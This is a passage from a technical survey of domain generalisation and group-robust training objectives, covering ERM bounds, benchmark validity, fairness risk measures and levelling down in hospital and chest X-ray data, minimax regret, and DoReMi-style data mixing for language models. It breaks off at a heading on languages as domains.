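The proof of the lower bound combines two extreme cases. In one, there is a single domain, so the task is ordinary learning from $mn$ examples. In the other, every domain consists of one example repeated $n$ times, so any objective has only $m$ different examples to learn from, however large $n$ is. With three training domains, that is three examples.

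The result assumes that the training domains and the new ones are independent draws from the same population, as in QRM, and that the right label for a given input, or its probability, is the same in every domain (covariate shift). The comparison uses the average risk over domains. Gouk and colleagues also study two narrower settings, one where the domains can differ only by a limited amount and one where every input that can occur in one domain can occur in all. ERM remains hard to beat in both. In the second, a large amount of data from a single domain can be enough if the model class contains the true labelling rule.

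The theorem does not rule out better results in bad domains, since two models with the same average risk can differ greatly in their worst domain. Nor does it rule out better average results, because bounds of "the same order" decrease at the same rate but can have different constants. If the complexity terms in the two bounds fall exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the upper bound for ERM is about ten times the lower bound for all methods. A method could halve ERM's excess risk without contradicting the theorem.

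Both versions conclude that a model meant for new domains needs stronger regularisation than one meant for familiar domains, because it can overfit to the training domains as well as to the training examples. This seems sounder than the claim about ERM's rivals. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of regularisation by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, and report that this works better than ordinary validation for linear models on pretrained features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite for whole networks. One difference is that, with only three training domains, leaving out another means the trial models learn from two, and the best settings for two domains may not be the best for three.

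### Are these the right datasets?

Colored MNIST violates the covariate shift assumption because the probability of a label for a given coloured digit changes between domains. In the other DomainBed datasets, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photo of one. Because the theorem and the benchmark both mostly concern this kind of shift, they support each other less than they seem to.

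*Spawrious* (2023) similarly notes that DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, tests generalisation to new domains but does not focus on spurious correlations. Waterbirds and CelebA have spurious correlations but no new domains. Colored MNIST has both, but it is artificial.

On many popular domain generalisation datasets, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. ERM often has the highest accuracy in both. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this happens because the datasets lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test.

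In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour is more accurate than one that uses shape in the training domains, but less accurate in the test domain. This reversal never happens on benchmarks that show "accuracy on the line", where models with higher training-domain accuracy also have higher test-domain accuracy. A model that gives up a useful shortcut there loses accuracy in every domain, so V-REx cannot gain accuracy on such a benchmark by ignoring one.

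This objection seems right about spurious features, but the DomainBed results still show that ERM copes about as well as its rivals with a change of camera or drawing style. If most shifts in practice are like that, ERM is a sensible default. A benchmark can settle how common the harmful shifts are only if its domains represent those in use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about this too, noting that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggest hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

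Harmful shifts may also be present in these datasets without affecting the overall score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do not tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. It found subsets whose images had recognisable content in common. The shared content matters because a search through thousands of images could find a subset with almost any pattern by chance. The result gives some support to the suspicion that averages hide failures, though these failures are among images and not among whole domains.

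*Change is Hard*, another benchmark, tested many methods on datasets with known groups. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best methods often differ from one of these datasets to another, and concluded that some of the datasets are not valid tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that an objective with a good average rank will work on a new problem.

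*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a reason for the disagreement. Methods that use domain or group labels should work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between domains, like colour in Colored MNIST and the background in Waterbirds. The shifts in DomainBed are mostly subtle and involve many features. The amount of data also matters. On the paper's milder version of Colored MNIST, IRM was 3 points more accurate than ERM with 500 training examples but only 1 point more accurate with 2,000.

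### Larger pretrained networks

All the DomainBed scores above come from networks that are small by current standards. Changing the pretrained network, or backbone, has since produced much larger gains. On TerraIncognita, ERM scores 46.1% and EQRM 47.8% with a ResNet-50, while an undated leaderboard, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, lists scores of 60% to 70% for newer backbones. No method in the tables above exceeds 41.5% on DomainNet, but HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists several results above 62%. Most of these use CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions from the web.

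The leaderboards mix different backbones, training methods and ways of choosing settings, so they cannot isolate the effect of the objective. A few entries are easier to compare because they share the RegNetY-16GF backbone. On TerraIncognita, two methods with different objectives, GMDG and MIRO, score 65.0% and 64.3% when combined with SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training. GMDG without SWAD scores 60.7%. Averaging the weights therefore raised GMDG's score by more than 4 points, while the two objectives differed by less than 1 point. This report compares neither objective, and a fair test of the ones it does compare would train ERM, group DRO, V-REx and EQRM on the same large backbone.

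The top entry in the DomainNet list, PromptStyler, scores 65.5%. It is described as source-free, meaning that it generates different styles from text prompts instead of training on images from the source domains. It therefore uses no objective that compares training domains. CLIP's training images very probably included clip art, paintings and sketches, so holding out one of these domains no longer guarantees that it is new to the model. A high score may mean that pretraining has already covered the shift, leaving little for V-REx or EQRM to improve.

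*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new training objective for domains that differ both in how common each class is and in what it looks like, and reports state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. The paper also presents a bound to explain why ERM is insufficient. But the bound on the difference in features includes the diameter of the whole feature space, which that difference can never exceed. It would therefore hold for any network, including one trained with ERM, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

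The choice of backbone appears to matter far more than the choice between these objectives when the pretraining data already cover the change of style. The effect of the backbone is less clear when a shortcut reverses in a setting that pretraining did not cover. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. DomainNet scores cannot show whether he is right, because a larger backbone can raise them without depending less on shortcuts.

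## Patient groups: equal risk when some groups are harder to predict

In fairness research, equal risk is often the goal itself, whereas on the image benchmarks it was only a means of doing well in new domains. The groups are usually sets of people, such as men and women or patients of different ages, and the same groups appear in the training and test data. But some groups may be harder to predict than others, however well anyone trains the model.

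### Fairness as a property of the group risks

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same risk, meaning average loss. Real models rarely achieve this, so Williamson and Menon propose minimising a single score computed from all the group risks. They set seven conditions for the score, including monotonicity, aversity and convexity. Monotonicity means that the score must not fall if some groups' risks rise and none fall. Aversity means that the score must be above the mean risk whenever the risks differ. Convexity keeps the training problem convex if the losses and the set of models are convex.

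The quantile fails the aversity condition. In the opening comparison, model A's 0.8-quantile was 0.3, below its mean of 0.4. The superquantile meets all seven conditions, and Williamson and Menon make it their main example. With $n$ groups and $m_s$ examples in group $s$, they solve

$$\min_{f,\,\rho}\ \Big\{\rho+\frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{s}\max\Big(\frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{j:\,s_j=s}\ell(y_j,f(x_j))-\rho,\ 0\Big)\Big\}.$$

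This is the earlier formula for the superquantile, with groups in place of domains and $\rho$ in place of $t$. Williamson and Menon link its two extremes to principles of justice: the average risk ($\alpha$ near 0) to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, and the largest risk ($\alpha$ near 1) to John Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first.

The formula gives every group the same weight, but a developer could instead weight groups by size, which matters for small groups. If the group with the highest risk makes up 4% of patients, it fills only two fifths of the worst 10% when groups are weighted by size, but all of it when there are five equally weighted groups.

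In a test on census data, with gender as the group and income as the label, Williamson and Menon found that raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced both accuracy and unfairness. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' true positive rates (the share of positive cases that the model finds), so the test does not directly show whether the group risks became more equal.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives bounds on how far the superquantile of group risks in a sample can be from its true value. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) suggests that risk measures can make performance more consistent even when each person's group is unknown. However, the superquantile over individual examples did worse than ERM in the *Change is Hard* benchmark, which gives little support to this suggestion.

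### Levelling down with two groups

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of older and younger patients. The lowest risk any model can achieve is 0.30 for the older patients, who often have several illnesses at once, and 0.10 for the younger ones. Suppose also that one model achieves both. Making the risks equal then requires raising the risk for the younger patients to at least 0.30. This doesn't help the older patients, and it raises the average risk from 0.20 to at least 0.30.

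V-REx goes part of the way. If the older patients' risk stays at 0.30 and the gap between the groups is $g$, its score is

$$0.60-g+\beta\,\frac{g^2}{4},$$

which is lowest at $g=2/\beta$ once $\beta$ exceeds 10. At $\beta=20$, V-REx raises the younger patients' risk to 0.20, and at $\beta=100$ to 0.28. The Gaussian version of QRM switches more abruptly. It leaves the younger patients at 0.10 if $\alpha$ is below about 0.76 and raises them all the way to 0.30 if $\alpha$ is above that.

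Both objectives can do this because they violate monotonicity. Williamson and Menon also exclude the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation from their class of scores, but their reason, that it is not convex, is wrong because the standard deviation is convex. The score should be excluded because it violates monotonicity. With two equally large groups, a multiple above 1 is enough for the score to improve when the better-off group gets worse.

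A score can penalise differences between groups without this side effect. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses a score that adds a penalty for groups' deviations from the average risk. The score is a coherent risk measure, which is monotone by definition, so making a group worse off can never improve it.

### Minimax without waste

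Group DRO doesn't require equal risks. Its objective has the same value for group risks of 0.30 and 0.10 as for 0.30 and 0.30, as with models A and C in the opening comparison.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, remove this indifference by requiring the model to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other available model has a lower risk in some group without a higher risk in another. Among the Pareto-optimal models, they choose one with the lowest maximum risk. In the hospital example, this must be the model with risks of 0.30 and 0.10, because it has a lower risk than the levelled-down model for younger patients and no higher risk for older ones.

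*Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses a weaker form of the Pareto condition, which rejects a model only if another model lowers the risk of every group. The paper shows that any model that meets this condition and has equal risks across groups also has the lowest possible maximum risk. But the condition does not rule out the levelled-down model, because no model can lower the older patients' risk.

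Martinez and colleagues also prove that no equal-risk model gives any group a lower risk than the minimax Pareto model does. All groups have the same risk under an equal-risk model, so that risk is also the model's maximum and cannot be below the lowest possible maximum. Under the minimax Pareto model, no group's risk is above that lowest maximum.

With three or more groups, even a Pareto-optimal model can have a smaller gap but a higher maximum risk than another model. For example, one model might have risks of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30, a gap of 0.20, while another has risks of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.32, a gap of 0.12. Neither model is better for every group, but the one with the smaller gap has a highest risk of 0.32 rather than 0.30.

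The same paper explains when one model can serve all groups well. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the cross-entropy risk of group $a$ under a Pareto-optimal model $h$ is

$$R_a(h)=H(Y\mid X,a)+\mathbb{E}_{X\mid a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X,a)\,\big\|\,h(X)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the label given the features, and no training objective can lower it. The second measures how far the shared model's probabilities are from the correct ones for that group. It disappears if the features have the same relation to the label in every group, or if they identify the patient's group. In either case, one model can reach the lowest possible risk in every group, so reweighting the groups cannot lower any group's risk further.

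### Health records

Real hospital data may be close to that situation. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days for 212,140 patients at Stanford. They also predicted deaths in two intensive care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They grouped the patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. The model's inputs included age and sex in all three databases, and race and ethnicity at Stanford.

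The baseline was ERM on all patients together. They compared it with separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, choosing settings by the worst group's result, and five versions of group DRO. Three measures served for the comparison:

- the average loss;
- the calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted probability and the estimated true one;
- the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.

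The baseline predicted deaths at Stanford with an AUC of 0.827. The AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. Across 13 groups and three measures, group DRO produced one improvement in 39 comparisons. It lowered the calibration error for patients aged 75 to 90 by 0.0037, from 0.0068. With the 95% confidence intervals that Pfohl and colleagues used, chance alone would produce about one such improvement if group DRO made no difference.

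The simpler alternatives did slightly better. Equal sampling lowered the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030, and separate models improved calibration for the two youngest groups. Choosing settings by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but not the worst group's, and it worsened overall calibration.

The results for the other four tasks were similar. No method improved on the baseline for readmissions, and the baseline was always best in intensive care. For long stays, separate models and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss.

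When Pfohl and colleagues applied group DRO to age groups, loss and calibration error rose and AUC fell for younger patients, by amounts that varied greatly between versions of the method. The aim had been to help the worst group without harming the rest.

These results are strong evidence against large benefits from group DRO on large datasets of this kind, but they do not exclude small ones. Some groups had few deaths, so their confidence intervals were wide. Pfohl and colleagues also fixed group DRO's network size and learning rate at the values that worked best for ERM, which may have worsened its results. They suggest that better results for a group may require more data from it, or new measurements that make its outcomes easier to predict.

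### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found much the same with images. They trained networks on two large collections of X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture, or the absence of any finding. They compared ERM with nine alternatives, including group DRO and ERM with equally sampled groups. No method significantly outperformed equal sampling in the worst group on any measure, and equal sampling only sometimes beat plain ERM.

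Four of the methods were designed for equalised odds, meaning equal true and false positive rates in every group. This differs from equal risk, but it can also lead to levelling down. Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weight for three of these methods and compared the results across patients' ethnic groups. The gaps closed at large weights, but no group improved on any measure at any weight. AUC fell, and loss and calibration error rose.

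This is worse than levelling down in the two-group example, where the older patients stayed at 0.30. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the groups' distributions of predictions, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction incurs no penalty. Constant prediction caused a similar problem for V-REx on Colored MNIST.

Zhang and colleagues then investigated why the networks did so much worse for older patients. A program had produced the training labels from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as having no finding, and agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. The labels were worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40, with no significant differences by sex or ethnicity.

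Part of the age gap may therefore come from the labels. If so, weighting the oldest patients more heavily means relying more on the least reliable data in training. The measured gap may also differ from the real one, because the test labels came from the same program. Correcting the labels would address both problems, which no training objective can do.

### For and against strict equality

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the field for what it calls "strict egalitarianism by default". If researchers measure fairness only by how performance is distributed between groups, they can correct unfairness only by redistributing performance. Making one group worse off ("levelling down") then counts as progress, although the field's stated aim is to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. The paper does not claim that levelling down is always wrong, but it finds that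 researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. It proposes an approach based on harms.

There are still reasons to want equal risk across groups. Laws or policies may require it. If a model decides who gets scarce hospital beds, accurate predictions for one group can put the others at a disadvantage, because the patients compete for the same beds. A rule against unequal performance might also lead a developer to collect better data on the group that does badly.

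None of these reasons requires a penalty during training. Martinez and colleagues show that if equal risks are required, one can start from the minimax Pareto model and make its predictions worse for the better-off groups. The result is at least as good for every group as any other equal-risk model. In the two-group example, the hospital would have to deliberately worsen its predictions for younger patients, for instance by replacing some of those predictions with random ones. Few hospitals would agree to that, but a large variance penalty has the same effect without anyone explicitly choosing it.

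Zhang and colleagues conclude that not every gap between groups needs correcting, since the task may be harder for some patients. That is true, but a gap can also come from bad labels or missing measurements. Checking whether groups have equal risk, and looking for the cause when they don't, seems more useful than training the model to equalise it.

### Subtracting the lowest achievable risk

Another approach is to compare the model's loss for each group with the lowest loss achievable for that group. This may be necessary in the Stanford data, where in-hospital death rates were 0.7% for patients aged 18 to 30 and 4.1% for those aged 75 to 90. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. An objective based on the largest loss would therefore concentrate on the older patients even if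 the model came equally close to the lowest achievable loss in both groups.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract the lowest achievable risk before taking the maximum:

$$\min_f\ \max_e\ \Big[R_e(f)-\min_{f'}R_e(f')\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the regret. For the hospital, it is the risk minus 0.30 for older patients and the risk minus 0.10 for younger patients. The model that achieves both of these risks has zero regret, while the levelled-down model has a regret of 0.20 for younger patients. Minimax regret therefore rules out levelling down here, without a separate Pareto condition.

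It also gives a different answer when no single model can achieve both. Suppose that the hospital can choose only between these two:

| Model | Risk, older | Risk, younger | Largest risk | Gap | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Group DRO selects P, as does V-REx with a large penalty. Compared with Q, P has a risk 0.12 higher for younger patients and 0.02 lower for older ones. Minimax regret selects Q.

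Agarwal and Zhang prove a similar point with a small estimation problem. One distribution always gives the value 0.1, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean with either 0.3 or 0.6 under squared error. The estimate 0.6 has the smaller maximum risk (0.26 compared with 0.29), because the second distribution's noise adds 0.25 to the risk of any estimate. But 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 on the constant distribution, while the estimate 0.3 has a regret of at most 0.03 on either distribution.

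Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where they consider minimax regret's choice worse than Group DRO's. Three models have the following risks in two domains: (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4). The lowest achievable risks are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimax regret picks the second model, whose risk is 0.01 lower than the third's in the first domain but 0.5 higher in the second. Group DRO picks the third model. The two methods differ here because regret in the first domain is measured against the first model, which is useless in the second domain.

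The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest achievable risk. Estimating it takes an extra model for each group, which is feasible for 13 patient groups but hardly for the 44,930 training domains in the molecule dataset. A large network can also fit any group's training data perfectly, which makes the estimate zero and regret equal to risk. The developer then needs held-out data, and the estimate is accurate only if the extra model is close to the best one. At Stanford, separate models for each group were generally no better than the shared one, so an estimate based on them could be too high.

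Estimates of a group's lowest risk are unreliable when the group is small. In Agarwal and Zhang's theory, the sampling error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of examples, and in their basic method every group's guarantee includes the largest of these errors. A second version scales each group's regret to limit this effect. The Stanford training set contained about 5,100 Black patients, of whom about 100 died in hospital, so the estimate for that group would depend on very few deaths.

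Pfohl and colleagues tried a simpler correction in one of their versions of group DRO, subtracting the loss of a model that uses only the group's death rate. When they grouped patients by age, this version harmed performance least of the five but did not beat ERM. The correction is a rough substitute for regret because it accounts for how common deaths are in a group but not for how well the patients' records predict them.

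Regret can also hide unfair disadvantages. If older patients have worse labels or fewer tests, the lowest risk that any model can achieve for them is higher, and regret subtracts that risk. A hospital that reported only regrets could show zero regret for every group while serving older patients badly.

### Choosing the groups

All these objectives take the groups as given. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers choose the wrong groups. A chest X-ray network that did better for one sex inspired their design. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the network was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women.

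They built four datasets with the same structure, from handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. For the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the other attribute was the patient's sex. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training examples for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, it matched in half of the examples for both sexes.

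On validation data with the same bias as the training data, ERM's accuracy on the X-rays differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced test data, the gap was 5.2 points by sex and 22.0 by pacemaker. A developer who grouped patients by the largest validation gap would therefore have chosen sex, although the pacemaker was the cause.

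Alloula and colleagues then trained models with different groupings. The next table gives averages for group DRO and equal sampling over the four datasets. Accuracy and gap refer to the attribute that corresponds to sex in each dataset.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Sex or its counterpart | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |
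| Label and shortcut | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| Label, shortcut, and sex or its counterpart | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Label and shortcut, half of the group labels wrong | 74.1 | 5.6 |

Grouping by sex did not narrow the gap between the sexes. The small loss of accuracy in the table is within the variation between runs, but across all four methods and datasets, this kind of grouping lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The best results for men and women came from groupings that included the shortcut. Those groupings still worked when many of the group labels were wrong, so a developer who knows the cause of a gap does not need perfect records of it.

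Grouping by sex failed for the same reason that group DRO failed on Colored MNIST. Under any weighting of the two sexes, the shortcut still matches the label in at least 80% of the data. Groups based on both label and shortcut let the developer reduce that share to 50%. After this reweighting, most of the examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label come from one sex, so adding sex to the groups helps a little more.

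The X-rays in this experiment came from real patients, but Alloula and colleagues selected them to create the bias, and they knew exactly which attribute caused it. A hospital rarely knows this. Alloula and colleagues advise developers to look for the cause of a gap before trying to correct it, and to leave the training method alone if they have no idea what the cause is.

The experiment did not test a penalty on differences in risk. As on Colored MNIST, V-REx could in principle remove the shortcut, even if given only each patient's sex. This would work only if the two sexes were otherwise equally easy to predict, a form of domain homoskedasticity. If one were harder, the same penalty would level down, raising the risk for the easier sex. When researchers in the X-ray case behind the experiment balanced the test data for drains and wires, the network did equally well for both sexes, so they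 could tell that the gap had come from the shortcut.

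## Language models trained on many domains or for many groups of users

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its domains can be sources such as Wikipedia, topics such as politics, or languages. Later in training, when developers use people's preferences to shape the model's answers, a domain can also be a group of people.

As with older and younger patients, some of these domains are harder than others, however good the model is. For example, the words of a news story are harder to predict than a line of code, which often has only one sensible continuation. Unlike the networks that memorised Waterbirds, a language model usually sees each text in a huge corpus only once or a few times and cannot bring its loss to zero. The weights on the domains therefore affect the finished model.

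### Restaurant reviews in a corpus of news

Adding unrelated text to the training data can make a language model worse. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews and measured its perplexity on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between 32 equally likely words. The model's perplexity was 32 when it was trained on reviews alone, and 43 when it was trained on the same number of reviews mixed with enough news to make up 90% of the data. But the number of training steps also seems to have been the same, so part of the increase may arise because the model was trained on each review a tenth as often.

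The superquantile objective trains on the share of the data with the highest loss. It fails badly when applied to single sentences, because the sentences with the highest loss include garbled ones that nobody would want the model to produce. In the experiment, training on the worst fifth of sentences gave a perplexity above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news.

Oren and colleagues apply the superquantile to topics, because a few garbled sentences hardly affect a topic's average loss. They infer ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together, and assign each sentence to the topic that best accounts for its words. The language model never receives the topic as an input, so it also works on text whose topic is unknown.

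A second change concerns the loss. If $p_z$ is the share of training sentences in topic $z$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_z q_z\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\mid z\big]-H_z\Big),\qquad q_z\le\frac{p_z}{1-\alpha},$$

where the weights $q_z$ sum to one and $H_z$ is the lowest loss that any model could reach on that topic. This is the idea behind minimax regret, with a superquantile in place of the maximum. Suppose the mixed model had a loss of 4.5 on news, of which 4.4 was unavoidable. Its loss on reviews was about 3.8, compared with 3.5 for the model trained on reviews alone. The raw losses would put the weight on news, where the model could gain only 0.1, but the excess losses put it on reviews, where it could gain 0.3.

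$H_z$ is unknown, so Oren and colleagues estimate it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. This model is crude, but an error in $H_z$ that is the same for every topic doesn't change which topics are worst.

The algorithm ranks the topics by their average excess loss so far and, as in the five-hospital example, gives each its maximum weight, starting with the worst, until the weights sum to 1. Suppose $\alpha=0.8$ and three topics, ordered from worst to best, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the sentences. The worst topic gets a weight of $0.1/0.2=0.5$, the next gets the remaining 0.5, and the largest gets nothing. Training steps are five times the normal size on the first topic's sentences and 2.5 times on the second's. In practice, Oren and colleagues kept every topic at a tenth of its normal weight or more, and did not raise $\alpha$ above 0.8, because training became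 unstable.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, the method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by adding news. Without the baseline $H_z$, training concentrated almost entirely on news. The method also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data but closely resemble restaurant reviews.

The loss in performance on news is harder to judge, because Oren and colleagues report no perplexity for it. ERM did better on common news sentences, and the average over the training mixture very probably got worse, since news made up 90% of it. When the training data contained only reviews, so that the caution was unnecessary, a model trained at $\alpha=0.8$ was 2 points worse than ERM.

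### DoReMi: using group DRO to choose the mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, and then train the real model in the ordinary way. Their main dataset is The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions and code. Its creators set the default proportions by rules of thumb. The method has five steps:

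1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size on batches that draw equally from all domains. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's, and replace negative differences with zero. The average over a domain's tokens is its excess loss $\lambda_i$.
3. After each batch, update the $k$ domain weights by
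$$q_i\leftarrow(1-c)\,\frac{q_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\lambda_j}}+\frac{c}{k},\qquad c=0.001,$$
and use them to scale the proxy's next training step.
4. Average the weights over the whole run and discard the proxy.
5. Train a large model, with 8 billion parameters, on text drawn in those proportions.

Steps 1 to 4 take 8% of the computation that the large model needs. The update is the same as in group DRO, except that it uses the excess loss and a constant $c$ that keeps every weight above zero.

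The excess loss is a rough estimate of regret because the reference model is no better than the proxy. If the default mixture contains too little of some domain, the reference model does poorly there, and the proxy's excess loss can look small even though both models could improve. Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the procedure, each time training a new reference model with the latest domain weights. On GLaM, a dataset with eight domains, the first round's mixture did about as well as equal proportions. The second round's mixture matched the performance of proportions that earlier researchers had tuned on the tasks used for testing.

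The next table gives the results on The Pile for 8-billion-parameter models. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering and word-prediction tasks.

| Mixture | Worst domain, log-perplexity | Average, log-perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.71 | 1.64 | 20.0 |
| DoReMi, 70M proxy | 1.63 | 1.53 | 21.1 |
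| DoReMi, 150M proxy | 1.56 | 1.52 | 22.5 |
| DoReMi, 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 26.6 |
| DoReMi, 1B proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22.4 |

With the 280M proxy, perplexity fell from 5.5 to 4.3 in the worst domain and improved in all 22. The average improved almost as much, so there was no trade-off between average and worst-case performance. The model also reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

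These gains came from a large change in the data mixture. General web pages (the Pile-CC domain) rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%, or from about 11 billion tokens to half a billion. Log-perplexity on those papers still improved, from 1.60 to 1.46.

Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, that very unpredictable ones gain little from extra examples, and that training on text in between improves predictions in all domains. In their illustration, three domains use the same three tokens. One always repeats a single token, one picks among all three with equal probability, and one lies in between. A model that starts out giving every token equal probability already predicts the random domain as well as possible, so training on examples from it only adds noise. Replacing those examples with ones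 from the other two domains lowers the error in all three.

No real source of text matches an untrained model's predictions like that. The explanation also requires domains that differ greatly in predictability, but the default model's log-perplexities in the 22 domains all lie between 1.58 and 1.71. That range is surprisingly narrow for code, court opinions, mathematics exercises and chat logs, which is a reason to treat the perplexity results with some caution.

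The gains were more modest in smaller experiments. When the proxy and the final model were the same size, DoReMi lowered the worst domain's log-perplexity from 2.39 to 2.19 at 280 million parameters, but only from 1.94 to 1.92 at 1 billion, and not at all at 510 million. The mixture is also sensitive to the proxy's size. With the 280M proxy, 61% of the mixture was web pages from Pile-CC and 10% was web pages from another collection, OpenWebText2. With the 1B proxy, Pile-CC's share was 12% and OpenWebText2's was 33%.

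### When group DRO trains the model itself

The proxies are complete language models trained with group DRO, so they can be compared directly with models trained with ERM. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had a log-perplexity of 2.11 in its worst domain, compared with 1.94 for a model of the same size trained with ERM on the default mixture, and it was worse in all 22 domains. The proxies with 510 and 760 million parameters were also worse in all 22. Only the smallest proxy did better than ERM in its worst domain (2.33 compared with 2.39).

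Group DRO therefore found useful proportions but trained the larger models poorly. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the weights are applied. The proxy draws equally from all domains and scales its training steps by the weights, while the final model draws more text from the domains with high weights. Reweighting and subsampling also gave different results on the image benchmarks, but there the reason was memorisation.

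When Xie and colleagues left out the reference model and chose the mixture by the proxy's raw loss, a 280M model trained on that mixture had a log-perplexity of 2.66 in its worst domain, compared with 2.39 for the default mixture. The objective was aimed at the hardest domain but did not help it, much as Oren and colleagues had found with news.

### Later work on mixtures

Learned mixtures have done less well in other tests. *Aioli* (2024) compared existing data mixing methods with stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source. It used models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of text sources. Each existing method did worse than stratified sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. The paper's own method beat stratified sampling on all six, but by only 0.27 points on average. A developer considering DoReMi should therefore train at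 least one small model on equal proportions for comparison, since the default proportions of The Pile may be easy to beat.

The length of the proxy run can also matter. *Aioli* notes that proportions learned in a short run may be poorly suited to a longer one, and found that adjusting them during the final run lowered perplexity in 28 of 30 cases. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) criticises DoReMi for the computation a long proxy run takes. Because the model sees each text only once, the measured losses are noisy and the weights swing widely, so the method may have to go through much of the corpus before the weights settle. Xie and colleagues saw the weights stabilise after about 50,000 steps, or 26 billion tokens.

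Some mixing methods optimise for a target other than the worst domain. *LinMix* (2026) divides 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, or into 288 combinations of topic and format, such as academic writing about science. It then looks for the mixture with the lowest loss on a chosen benchmark's training questions. This suits a developer who knows what the model is for. Finer domains would make DoReMi riskier. Xie and colleagues warn that a worst-case objective over many tiny domains can put all its weight on a few odd examples.

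### Languages as domains

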